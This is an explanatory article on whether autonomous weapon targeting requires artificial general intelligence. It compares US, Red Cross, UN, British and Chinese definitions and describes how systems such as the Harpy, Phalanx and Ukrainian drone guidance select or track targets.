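# Does autonomous military targeting require artificial general intelligence?

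## What is a targeting decision, and what is general intelligence?

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and one recurring disagreement is over how intelligent the machine has to be. Some governments, campaigners and engineers have held that a machine would need at least human-level intelligence to take over human targeting decisions. Others point to weapons that have selected targets for decades using simple sensors and rules.

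The two camps tend to have different decisions in mind. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Sari (2026) gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli munition that flies to an area, circles there and dives on any radar whose signal matches its stored library of hostile air-defence radars. Matching signals requires no understanding of war. By contrast, a hypothetical officer watching a drone's video feed of a man digging beside a road must work out whether the man is laying a mine or clearing a drain, decide whether the law allows an attack on him, and judge whether the attack would be worth the danger to the family in the house behind. In ordinary speech the munition and the officer both "select a target", and much of the argument about general intelligence comes from using one phrase for both.

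### How armed forces choose a target

Most definitions of autonomous weapons depend on target selection, but there is no authoritative account of what selection involves. Sari looks for one in the joint targeting cycle, the procedure that NATO forces follow. In this long process, people apply one criterion after another to narrow a large pool of candidates to a short list of approved targets.

Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners know to exist. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's political body, approves the sets of targets that may enter the process, and the commander issues guidance. Analysts search for people and objects of interest, locate them, and build a file on each that records what it is, what it does, and how much the enemy's operations depend on it. Anything that meets the standard joins a Candidate Target List. Reviewers check whether the intelligence is accurate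 and current, then validate each target by asking whether it is a lawful military objective and whether an attack would comply with the rules of engagement. Targets that pass go on a Joint Target List or, if attacks on them need special limits, a Restricted Target List; other entries go on a No-Strike List. Planners estimate the harm to civilians and weigh it against the military gain. The commander ranks the remaining targets and approves a final list, which serves as an order to the units below. Days or weeks may pass between validation and attack, so the crew must still make a "positive identification" before firing, to confirm that they are aiming at the target headquarters validated.

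Dynamic targeting deals with targets that planners did not include in time: known targets that nobody had located, targets they had identified but passed over, and targets that nobody expected. Staff work through seven steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess), often within a single cell. They apply the same criteria, but faster and less formally. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff concede in their doctrine that such targets "might not be characterized to the same level of detail". The man with the shovel would be a dynamic target, and if the unit watching him were already in a fight, the people holding the weapons might have to make the whole decision themselves.

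So selecting a target involves a chain of activities rather than a single moment of decision. Sari concludes that people could in principle hand each activity to a machine, and they have already handed over several. Project Maven, a US military programme, uses computer vision to detect and track objects in video and satellite imagery. Israel's Habsora system reportedly cross-references telephone, imagery and location data to suggest targets. Assessing the reliability of intelligence has been harder to automate because it depends on qualitative judgements about sources and context. No existing system runs the entire process. Sari cites legal and policy studies on the limits of machine judgement, not trials of recent AI models, so this is better evidence about current practice than about what software could do.

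### Perception, inference and value

The steps require different kinds of thinking. Lewis and Sweeney (2025), in *Exercising Cognitive Agency*, show this for one rule of war, proportionality, which forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. They break the rule into eight tasks. The first three are to gather information about civilians in the area, civilian objects, and the military advantage. The next two are to consider whether that information is good enough and to work out from it how much harm the attack would probably cause. The sixth is to decide how much harm would be excessive, which Lewis and Sweeney call a normative judgement. The last two are to compare the expected harm and advantage in light of that judgement, and to hold fire if the harm is too great.

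Gathering the information is largely perception, which means detecting whether something is there, where it is, and what it looks like. Estimating the harm is inference from what the sensors show to what they do not show. Whether that harm is excessive is a value judgement, so two officers could agree on every fact and casualty estimate and still disagree about it. Here, a "cognitive" decision is one that requires inference or a value judgement. Lewis and Sweeney use the word more broadly and also count perception as a cognitive task.

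In NATO's cycle, discovery and positive identification are mostly perceptual. Building the file, checking the intelligence and predicting civilian harm are inference. The council's choice of target sets, the commander's ranking and the proportionality decision depend on values, but also on a great deal of inference. Validation involves both, since reviewers must infer what a building is for and then apply a legal standard that leaves room for disagreement. Perception and inference also overlap in identification. A good enough picture may show whether an object is a tank, but the man with the shovel may look exactly the same whether he is burying a mine or clearing a drain, and a sharper camera would not help much.

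A Harpy does not need to make that sort of inference because people have made it beforehand. They have decided that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, assembled the library of signals and set how closely a signal must match. Sari compares this with a more demanding case based on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli firm Rafael that recognises targets in images. In standard use, the operator assigns each bomb a particular target. Sari imagines a version that searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions were unknown at launch.

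| Task | Kind of thinking | Harpy | Sari's freer SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide which classes of object are lawful targets | Inference and value | People, before launch | People, before launch |
| Build the target profile and set the required certainty | Inference and value | People, before launch | People, before launch |
| Search the area and detect candidates | Perception | Weapon | Weapon |
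| Match a candidate to the profile | Perception | Weapon, by radar signal | Weapon, by learned visual features |
| Rank several matches | Applying a rule that people wrote | Not part of Sari's case | Weapon |
| Follow the target until impact | Perception | Not needed | Weapon |

Both weapons use a target profile, the description that a sensor reading must match before the weapon attacks. The Harpy matches on the hostile emission that makes the object a target. The image-recognising bomb matches on visual features as a proxy for an object's legal status as a target, so its reliability depends on how well those features indicate that status. This delegates more of the targeting decision to the bomb than to the Harpy, but the bomb's task is still narrow.

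### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition of an autonomous weapon system that other writers borrow most often comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which describes a system that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group but a model of tank is not, so an operator who releases a weapon against any tank of that model in a valley has left the selection to the weapon.

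This distinction is harder to apply in the field. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a drone swarm that a brigade launches at a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the swarm hunts them down one by one, it is unclear whether it is still attacking the group that a human chose. In 2026, the White House ordered the Pentagon to review the directive within 90 days, and the article calls for the review to settle cases like this one.

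The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses a shorter definition, which Sari quotes: weapons that "select and engage" one or more targets "without human intervention". The UN's Group of Governmental Experts, which discusses these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, works from a "rolling text" that its chair keeps revising. In the version of 5 June 2026, a lethal autonomous weapon system combines one or more weapons with "functionally integrated" technology and can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening. A system still meets this definition if people program the set of possible targets or their characteristics, but not if the personnel responsible for the attack determine the specific target or group of targets.

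Delegates have argued for two years about the word "identify". The chair dropped it in May 2025, reasoning that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and restored it that December after some states objected that the two are distinct phases. Sari finds at least five meanings of the word in the debate, from detection by a sensor to the legal finding that something is a military objective. A camera can detect the man with the shovel, but it is difficult to determine whether he is a military objective.

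The rolling text is not binding. In the preface to the December version of the *Rolling text* (2025), the GGE on LAWS recorded its agreement as provisional until everything was settled. The June wording was also still changing. According to a United Nations transcript, Israel's delegate welcomed the addition of "with lethal force" and was still considering a replacement for "functionally integrated".

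None of these three definitions sets a minimum level of intelligence, though British and Chinese officials have at times proposed stricter ones. Under these three, a munition with a library of radar signals qualifies, but a highly intelligent program that advises a general does not, because it cannot fire anything.

Programs of that second sort, such as Maven and Habsora, are decision-support systems, which find, rank or recommend targets but do not themselves apply force. Sari notes that, by definition, at least one human decision comes between their output and an attack. Some delegates worry that a weapon would fall outside the UN definition even if a person merely rubber-stamped the machine's proposals. Lewis and Sweeney argue that rubber-stamping would not meet the standard existing law sets for the humans who apply it.

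### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the public debate uses looser terms that describe the human's place in a "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person selects or approves the target. With a human on the loop, it can attack by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. With humans out of the loop, the weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without human intervention.

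Writers match these terms to the official ones differently. Just Security matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised ones, which the directive treats as a type of autonomous weapon. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on lethal autonomous weapons, gives "semi-autonomous" as another name for "on the loop". "Semi-autonomous" can therefore mean either that a human picks each target or that a human can only veto the weapon's choices.

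The entry also treats the difference between "on" and "out of" the loop as a matter of degree. A commander can switch off a sentry gun, but the gun may fire far faster than anyone could react, in which case the off switch is poor evidence of supervision. The labels can also depend more on how a unit uses a weapon than on its hardware, so the same drone could change category without becoming more intelligent. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target, which puts the human in the loop.

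### Narrow AI, general-purpose models, AGI and superintelligence

Narrow AI is a system built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks, such as recognising vehicles in images. The SPICE-250's target recogniser is narrow AI. The Harpy uses an even simpler method, comparing signals with a stored library.

A general-purpose model is a large AI model, usually trained on text and images, that can attempt many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each, though it may not do all of them well. One example is Claude, made by Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute that was partly about Claude's possible use in fully autonomous weapons.

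Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at human level in knowledge and reasoning across all domains. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that significantly surpasses humans across all domains. Both are hard to test for. "Human-level" might mean as good as an average adult, a trained professional, or the best specialist alive. "All domains" might or might not include physical work, such as clearing a drain. Testers also have to choose whether to use exam questions or months of real work, and whether to judge average performance or the worst mistakes. A system can beat specialists in one field and fail at something a child finds easy in another, so the result depends on how testers weight the fields. Developers can also train a system for any published test, which makes a high score weaker evidence of ability in anything the test leaves out.

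There is no agreed test for AGI, so forecasters who give different dates for it may be predicting different things. The choice of test matters a great deal for targeting, because a model might pass an exam on the law of war and still misread the man with the shovel. An error rate acceptable in office work may also be too high for a weapon.

AGI is also distinct from moral agency, because reasoning as well as a person does not by itself make a machine responsible for its actions as a person is. *Warfare* describes a hypothetical machine with something like free will, in "a loop of its own", that might itself bear responsibility for a wrongful killing. The word "autonomous" would need a new meaning to describe it. No such machine exists, and *Warfare* suggests that even the AGI now in development may be no more than a fully autonomous weapon in the ordinary sense.

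### Three questions inside one claim

The claim that autonomous targeting requires AGI combines three questions, and a person can consistently answer yes to one and no to another.

1. Can a machine choose and hit a target without a human? This concerns bare capability. For hostile radars, the Harpy answers it, since it finds and attacks individual emitters whose locations nobody needed to know at launch.

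2. Can a machine do so as reliably and lawfully as a human? Here the answer depends on the target and the surroundings, on how often people make the same mistakes, and on what the law requires, including a duty to verify that a target is a military objective. A weapon that works against radars in an empty desert might do badly against men with shovels in a village.

3. Can a machine decide what ought to be a target at all? In both of Sari's cases people make that choice before launch. Sari considers a weapon that would run the whole selection process by itself unrealistic at present, for want of on-board computing power and access to the wider intelligence picture as well as judgement. Those shortages are technical, and engineers may overcome them. Whether a certain number of civilian deaths is excessive, or whether a class of people should be open to attack, is partly a dispute about values,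 and it is not obvious that greater intelligence would settle it.

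## Do some definitions of autonomous weapons assume human-level intelligence?

For years, British military doctrine defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The American, Red Cross and UN definitions require only that a weapon select and engage targets without human intervention. The Harpy meets these definitions but not the British one, because it does not understand its commander's intentions. A British official could therefore say that autonomous weapons did not yet exist while an American colleague said that they had existed for decades, even if the two agreed about what every existing weapon could do.

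### What the British definition requires

The wording goes back at least to a 2011 discussion paper from the UK Ministry of Defence, *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Joint Doctrine Note 2/11). The ministry wanted to distinguish "automated" from "autonomous" because companies and academics were using the terms interchangeably. In the paper, an automated system follows rules that people wrote in advance, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system understands what its commander wants, perceives its surroundings, and chooses among several courses of action to achieve it. People may supervise the system, but it does not depend on them. Its overall activity is predictable, though its individual actions may not be.

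Suppose a commander orders a drone to keep a road safe for a convoy until dusk. An automated drone would need a list of things to look for and a rule for responding to each. A drone that was autonomous in the British sense would have to work out for itself what threatened the road. It would have to notice a man with a shovel and choose between watching him, warning the convoy, rerouting it and attacking. It would also have to understand that killing a farmer who was clearing a drain might turn his village against the troops the convoy was supplying, even though the order did not mention the village.

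Fairly simple machines can do part of this. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes control systems that combine a model of the world with a numerical score for the goal, then search for the actions that score best. The Meteor air-to-air missile uses this method to find the quickest and most energy-efficient route to its target. It chooses among alternatives without supervision, but only after people have expressed their intent as numbers.

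The UK Ministry of Defence set a very high standard for "understanding" in the definition. It said autonomous systems would "in effect, be self-aware", would respond to events at least as well as a crewed aircraft, and would need the same situational understanding as a human. No unmanned aircraft in service or development met this standard. A machine that followed rules without that understanding would count as merely automated, however complex the rules were.

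A machine could in principle understand a battlefield as well as a pilot and still not be AGI, which has to match people across all domains. It might be useless at medicine, for example. But understanding a village at war takes a lot of general knowledge about people, which a system trained for one task seems unlikely to acquire. Self-awareness is a further requirement, which the usual definitions of AGI do not include.

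The ministry did not keep to its own distinction. It described C-RAM, which shoots down incoming rockets and shells, as "fully automated" in one passage and as an autonomous weapon in another. It also said it would be "only a small technical step" for an unmanned aircraft to fire based on its own sensors without asking a human, and considered this legal if the controlling system properly applied the law of war. Such an aircraft would be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, but the ministry discussed it under the heading of increasing automation.

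The 2011 note also makes a claim about which targets are hard for machines, which could be right or wrong however "autonomous" is defined. The ministry argued that distinction and proportionality often involve ambiguity, and that a machine would probably need "some form of artificial intelligence" to deal with it. Most estimates at the time put such technology between 5 and 15 years away. For easily distinguished targets in uncluttered surroundings, the ministry thought a degree of autonomous operation was "probably achievable now".

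The definition later moved into formal doctrine in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (JDP 0-30.2, 2017). The ministry has since withdrawn that publication too, and its withdrawal notice directs readers to a broader one, *UK Air Power*. The withdrawal does not prove that the ministry abandoned the wording, because in 2018 it had credited the definition to a separate glossary. It issued a new edition of that glossary, the *UK Terminology Supplement to NATOTerm*, in September 2023.

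### Narrow and general AI in the official papers

The 2011 note had no separate term for AGI, but the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (Joint Concept Note 1/18, 2018) did. It described AGI as a machine that can match a human brain at everything the brain can do, and left it out of scope. The ministry warned that the paper's assumptions and deductions would no longer be valid if AGI ever came near. Its forecasts of cheap massed drones and better target recognition therefore assumed narrow AI.

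In an annex to the paper, the ministry conceded that no agreed boundary separates automation from autonomy. In technical conversation, people call a machine autonomous if it runs for a long time, reacts well to events and needs little supervision, a description that can sometimes fit even a landmine. In legal and ethical debate, they tend to mean that it makes independent decisions, which the ministry thought arguably only sentient beings can do. It concluded that no machine has that kind of autonomy in the era of narrow AI, because a human always starts the machine on its task. Britain could therefore state that it neither operated nor planned to develop lethal autonomous weapons, while accepting that Phalanx, a naval gun that shoots down missiles, was "very highly automated".

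The same paper's lexicon repeated the old definition but left out the comment about self-awareness, which makes the definition easier to meet. The UK Ministry of Defence expected more capable AI to respond to "more abstract, higher level commands", which suggests that understanding intent is a matter of degree. A general-purpose model that turns a written goal into a plan arguably already understands intent to some degree.

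Boulanin and Verbruggen distinguished more sharply between two kinds of AI in a box on the subject. They described AGI as a general-purpose AI at least as intelligent as humans, able to make sense of the world for itself, and placed it "for now in the realm of science fiction". They said specialised AI, their term for narrow AI, was the only kind that existed. This division fits the AI of 2026 poorly, since today's general-purpose models are neither narrow nor AGI.

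Loitering weapons circle over an area before they attack. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen identified four operational models that could find, track and attack targets entirely by themselves after launch: the Harpy, the Harpy NG, the Harop and the Orbiter 1K, all Israeli. If only specialised AI existed at the time, none of the four needed AGI.

### China's five criteria

China set its own high bar in April 2018, in a submission to the UN talks that the disarmament archive Reaching Critical Will lists simply as "Position Paper". Lawfare, an American site on law and security, quoted the five characteristics by which China identified a lethal autonomous weapon:

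- **Lethality.** The weapon can kill.
- **Autonomy.** No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
- **Impossibility of termination.** Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- **Indiscriminate effect.** It kills and maims whatever the conditions, the setting or the target.
- **Evolution.** It learns from its environment and extends its own abilities further than people expected.

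None of these five characteristics requires human-level intelligence. Evolution comes closest, but a narrow program can also learn its one task better than its makers expected. The definition is hard to meet because a weapon must have all five. An old landmine arguably has four, since it kills, nobody controls it once it is laid, nobody can switch it off, and it explodes under anyone heavy enough. It fails the definition because it never learns. Few commanders would want a weapon that met the definition, because it would have to keep learning while still attacking soldiers and children alike.

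Defining the category this narrowly also lets a state support a ban without giving up much. CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) reports that on 13 April that year, China's delegation called for a ban only on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The two announcements were consistent under China's criteria, because a swarm that its operators could recall would fall outside the ban.

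Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, studied how China understands human control. In a passage reproduced in the online post *China's position on autonomous weapons*, they call the Chinese threshold extremely high, but report that the Chinese delegates they interviewed did not consider it narrow. They thought technology was advancing fast enough to make weapons that met it a real prospect soon.

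Four years later, China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) used the same five features to identify "unacceptable" weapons, which states should prohibit. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must stay under human control, comply with the law of war, and allow people to suspend them at any time. States would regulate these instead of banning them. China added that the two categories should not delay work on a definition, and invited more specific tests for autonomy and evolution.

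Some weapons would fit neither category. A weapon that nobody could recall, but that attacked only lawful targets and never learned, would lack two features of an unacceptable weapon. It would not be acceptable either, because people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon.

### One weapon under five definitions

| Definition | What the weapon must do | Does the Harpy meet it? |
|---|---|---|
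| U.S. Department of Defense | Select and engage targets without further human intervention | Yes |
| Red Cross | Select and engage targets without human intervention | Yes |
| UN rolling text, June 2026 | Identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening | Yes, if matching a radar signal counts as identifying |
| British, as explained in 2011 | Understand higher-level intent, with a human's grasp of the situation | No, it only compares signals with a library |
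| Chinese, 2018 | Have all five characteristics | No, it attacks only radars that match and does not learn |

It is less clear whether anyone can call off a Harpy in flight. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe an abort option for loitering weapons operating in a human-controlled mode. The Harpy's successors have this mode, but the original does not. If nobody can call it off, the Harpy falls into the gap in China's 2022 scheme.

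The Harpy is the same machine in every row, so any difference in its classification comes from the definitions. Under the British definition as the ministry explained it, autonomous targeting requires human-level intelligence by definition, because any weapon that selects targets without such intelligence is only "automated". Under the Pentagon's definition, the claim is false, because the Harpy is autonomous and lacks such intelligence. Neither result helps to decide whether a machine could judge the man with the shovel.

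### Is the bar too high or too low?

Critics said the British definition left out the weapons most in need of new rules. The campaign group Article 36 wrote in *Lords AI committee* that the definition put autonomous weapons "in the realm of science fiction". In April 2018, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence called it "clearly out of step" with the rest of the world and gave the government eight months to change it. The committee warned that without an agreed definition, Britain could find itself "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory" (quoted in Army Technology). Ministers replied that the UN group had not yet agreed on a definition either (Parallel Parliament).

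Five years later a second Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, heard much the same complaint. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts told it that the British definition set a very high and "possibly unattainable" bar, and that the mismatch with other states made it harder for Britain to lead the international debate. He recommended wording close to the American definition. He also asked the government to clarify its statement that it had no armed autonomous aircraft and did not intend to develop any, because it had ordered Switchblade 300 loitering munitions from the American firm AeroVironment. An operator has to approve each Switchblade strike, but company officials have claimed that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today". If AeroVironment removed the operator, the old British definition would still class the munition as automated rather than autonomous,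 so the government's statement would still be true.

Even if the objection is right, the law of war would still cover these weapons, as it covers any weapon. Britain, for example, put Phalanx and C-RAM through legal review before they entered service. These weapons would be exempt only from rules written specifically for autonomous weapons, but those are the rules being negotiated at the UN, so the exemption would still be significant.

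Defenders of a stricter definition reply that a loose one covers too many weapons. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe a landmine as following a single rule, to detonate if the weight on it falls within a certain range. A loose enough definition would count this as selecting a target. It would also include missile defences that navies have used for decades. Watts notes that Phalanx, in automatic mode, can detect, track and engage incoming missiles without immediate human supervision. C-RAM defends against incoming fire that leaves no time for a human to respond, so banning it would put the people it protects at risk. China similarly warns that general prohibitions could damage legitimate defence.

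The UK Ministry of Defence cited a Nevada law as a cautionary example. The law was meant to allow driverless cars on public roads, and it defined an autonomous vehicle as one that substituted AI for human decisions. The definition also covered ordinary cars with anti-lock brakes and crash-avoidance systems, which heavily restricted their sale, and Nevada soon repealed the law.

Nevada's mistake was to apply the same restrictions to everything the definition covered. A treaty could define autonomous weapons broadly, prohibit some and put conditions on the rest, as China's own 2022 paper proposes. It could then cover Phalanx without banning it. Negotiators would still have to agree on which weapons to prohibit, and they have found that no easier than agreeing on a definition.

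### What Britain and China hold in 2026

Britain appears to have dropped the old definition in its diplomacy without adopting another. In *Characterization of LAWS*, a 2023 statement to the UN talks, British diplomats asked for "characterisation rather than definitions". They argued that definitions risked drawing arbitrary lines, and that any based on particular technical qualities would soon be outdated. They preferred to ask which characteristics would make a weapon impossible to use lawfully. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness described the government as "visibly uncomfortable" with the term "autonomous weapons systems". The government had instead offered the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" for weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but the witness thought nobody had yet worked out what this meant.

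In its December 2023 report, the second Lords committee urged the government to "proceed with caution", according to Computer Weekly's *Lords committee urges caution on UK use of autonomous weapons*. Computer Weekly also reported that ministers were still reluctant to adopt a working definition when the Lords debated government policy.

Gerald Mako's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026) found no change in China's five criteria through the 2025 talks and no new Chinese working paper by early 2026. China says it would support a binding treaty "when the conditions are mature", meaning after states agree on what the treaty covers. In November 2025 it abstained when 156 states backed a UN resolution calling for faster progress. Mako objects that a weapon can fall well short of all five criteria and still be unable to tell civilians from combatants reliably.

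## How do existing weapons choose targets without general intelligence?

Since the 1980s, armed forces have used weapons that detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves. The SIPRI paper *A Primer on Autonomy* (Boulanin, 2016) counts at least 30 countries that have deployed them. A machine can therefore choose and hit a target without a human, at least when the target is a missile. Drones with cameras and small computers may now be doing the same with trucks and fuel tanks, but the evidence for that is much thinner, and most of it comes from one side in a war.

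Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, object to lumping such weapons together and sort them by what the software does. Their narrowest category, "last mile" autonomy, covers two arrangements. In one, the weapon makes the final choice of target within limits that designers or operators set in advance. In the other, a person controls the weapon, and software is ready to finish the mission if the radio link fails. With full mission autonomy, people give the machine a broad goal and it works out its own plan of attack. The examples are mostly aircraft still in development, such as Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a "wingman" for human pilots. Swarms, in which many drones coordinate with one another, are a separate category.

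The Harpy and a drone that looks for fuel tanks in its camera image both choose targets within preset limits, although they use very different technology. A drone that follows a truck its pilot chose belongs with the systems that take over when the link fails. Journalists may call any of these an "AI drone" or a "killer robot", so it helps to check, for each reported attack, whether a person chose the individual target.

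### Matching a signal

The American Phalanx and the Dutch Goalkeeper are guns that defend a ship at close range. A radar detects an incoming object, and a computer tracks it, aims the gun and fires. The computer can use if-then rules written by people to determine when to fire. A simplified rule might be to shoot any object that is heading for the ship and closing faster than a certain speed. Boulanin notes that controllers of this simple type succeed only where sensors can observe everything relevant. The sea around a warship nearly meets that condition. Radar can measure an object's position, speed and course, and the system does not need information about who launched the missile or why. The crew decides when to switch to automatic mode, so people can still judge whether harmless aircraft are nearby.

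The Harpy searches for its target, but it works on the same principle. It detects radar transmissions and dives on the source of any that match its stored library. A radar cannot work without transmitting the signal that the Harpy is built to find.

Other weapons use different signals in the same way. The American CAPTOR, a torpedo that waits underwater in a capsule, recognises submarines by their sound. Britain's Brimstone missile stores signatures of the targets it may attack. The LRASM, an American anti-ship missile, can pick out a specific vessel from a group, according to Wood and colleagues.

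Programming a computer to hit a missile in flight is easier than programming it to work out why a man is digging. Boulanin explains this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that it is comparatively easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, and very hard to make them match a one-year-old at perception and movement. The difficulty depends on whether someone can express the task in mathematics. Boulanin asks how precisely people can define the task, whether they can measure the result, how many possible actions the system has to consider, and how much it has to deal with other agents. "Stop anything that is about to hit the ship" is a precise task, and its result is easy to measure. A farmer in the next field might see at once that a man with a shovel is clearing a drain, but would struggle to write down a rule for recognizing this.

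Nobody chooses the individual missile that Phalanx fires at in automatic mode or the individual radar that a Harpy hits. Neither weapon depends on modern AI hardware, since both designs are older than the neural-network processors in today's drones.

### Recognising an object in a picture

A truck does not broadcast what it is. A weapon that hunts trucks usually has to recognise them in a camera image, and for this engineers use a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, divides recognition into detecting, classifying and tracking. A weapon that acts on the result must also compare it with a target profile and steer. For a drone hunting trucks, the whole process would go roughly like this:

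1. **Detect.** The network scans a frame of video and draws boxes around regions that probably contain an object.
2. **Classify.** It gives each box a label and a score, such as "truck, 0.87".
3. **Compare.** Another piece of software checks the label and score against the target profile. If people have listed trucks as targets and set the minimum score at 0.8, this truck qualifies.
4. **Track.** The software finds the same truck in each new frame and predicts where it will be next.
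5. **Steer.** The autopilot converts the truck's distance from the centre of the picture into commands for the motors, and keeps correcting until impact.

No step involves working out who is driving the truck or what it is carrying. People decided what to attack when they chose the training images, the list of classes and the minimum score. Their decision was less exact than that of the Harpy's programmers, because nobody can write out what the network has learned about trucks the way they can write out a radar frequency.

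The networks can be small. CSIS found that Ukrainian firms prefer to train small models on small datasets, because these run on cheap chips and engineers can retrain them quickly when the enemy changes its camouflage. One firm, ZIR System, makes a camera and computer about the size of a bar of soap. Its network, trained on open-source data, labels infantry, tanks, artillery, air defences, trucks, minivans and civilian cars. According to CSIS, the system locks on to targets from 1 km away. A drone could use the "civilian car" label to avoid civilian cars or to attack them, depending on the profile people load.

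South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile can lock on to fixed targets by itself in an emergency, using an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 images. Wood and colleagues calculate that the images would make 3.7 to 9.25 hours of video, depending on the frame rate. They doubt that this is enough training for a weapon likely to kill the people inside the vehicles it hits. The algorithm was trained for one task, on a tiny amount of data compared with what goes into a general-purpose model.

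A common processor for this work is the Jetson Orin, a small computing module that the American chipmaker Nvidia sells for robots and computer vision and that costs a few hundred dollars. Finding one in a wreck does not prove that the drone selected its own target, because the same board can help a drone navigate by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. Finding recognition software does not prove it either, since the software may only have highlighted objects for an operator to choose from.

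### Finishing an attack that a person began

The software has much less to do if a person picks the target. Drone manufacturers told CSIS that the VGI-9 was one of the most widely used targeting systems in Ukraine. The pilot flies the drone to the area by live video, searches for a target, confirms it by eye and switches on the lock. The onboard system then holds on to the selected point and flies the final approach without further input, though the pilot can still nudge the drone towards thinner armour if the radio link works. The VGI-9 also has a cruise control for flying through jamming on the way to the target area, which only holds height, speed and direction.

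The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, sells a camera and computer board that do a similar job for $50 to $100. The pilot flips a switch, and a red square appears around a target such as a moving truck. One algorithm follows the truck and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps refining the truck's outline. CSIS does not name the processor.

Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone of foam and plywood, originally used an even simpler method. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the operator locks on to a target and the software follows it as a patch of the image that stands out by contrast and movement. It does not classify the object, so it cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor. Russia still used the drone on a large scale, with about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 reported for September 2025.

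In each of these cases a person chose the individual target, so the drones are semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions, even though nobody can steer them once the link is lost. But an attack after contact is lost does not always mean that a person picked the target. ZIR is also working on missions in which a drone would fly without any communication and find, choose and attack targets itself within a set zone.

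The published hit rates for this kind of guidance are high. CSIS reports that it raises the share of strikes that succeed from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent, and that a target takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. There are reasons to be careful with these figures:

- They are estimates from interviews, not results of a trial. Several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on them, but some of those companies make the equipment.
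- The comparison depends on the pilot. Front-line operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap drones succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. Against a skilled pilot, the guidance would improve the odds by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.7, where the study's headline figure is three to four.
- A hit means reaching the target within a "reasonable radius". The drone will probably strike the tank, but not necessarily where the armour is weak.

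Even if the figures are right, they measure how often a drone reaches a target that a person has picked, so they are not evidence of how well a drone would pick one.

In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from August, cites a drone regiment analyst who described increasing use of drones that can complete an attack after losing contact with their operator. Also in August, *NYT* (2026), the Russian outlet Meduza's summary of a New York Times investigation, reported that both armies had so far used machine vision at scale only to lock on to targets an operator had already chosen. In September, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку* (2026) reported that AI could help drones and missiles recognise targets but could not yet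 fully replace the operator.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. KPBS (2021) reported that it can operate manually or autonomously and "purports" to use machine learning and real-time image processing. Its reputation for hunting people on its own comes from a paragraph by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which was monitoring an arms embargo. In 2020, Turkish-backed forces loyal to the government in Tripoli drove back those of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating troops.

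The "or" leaves open which weapon attacked whom. Bayraktar TB-2s, larger drones flown by human pilots on the ground, were used in the same campaign. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity", which describes their programming rather than a particular attack. In that passage, the panel gave no date, place or victim for any strike by a Kargu-2. The phrase "significant casualties" a few lines later refers to Pantsir air-defence systems, not to people.

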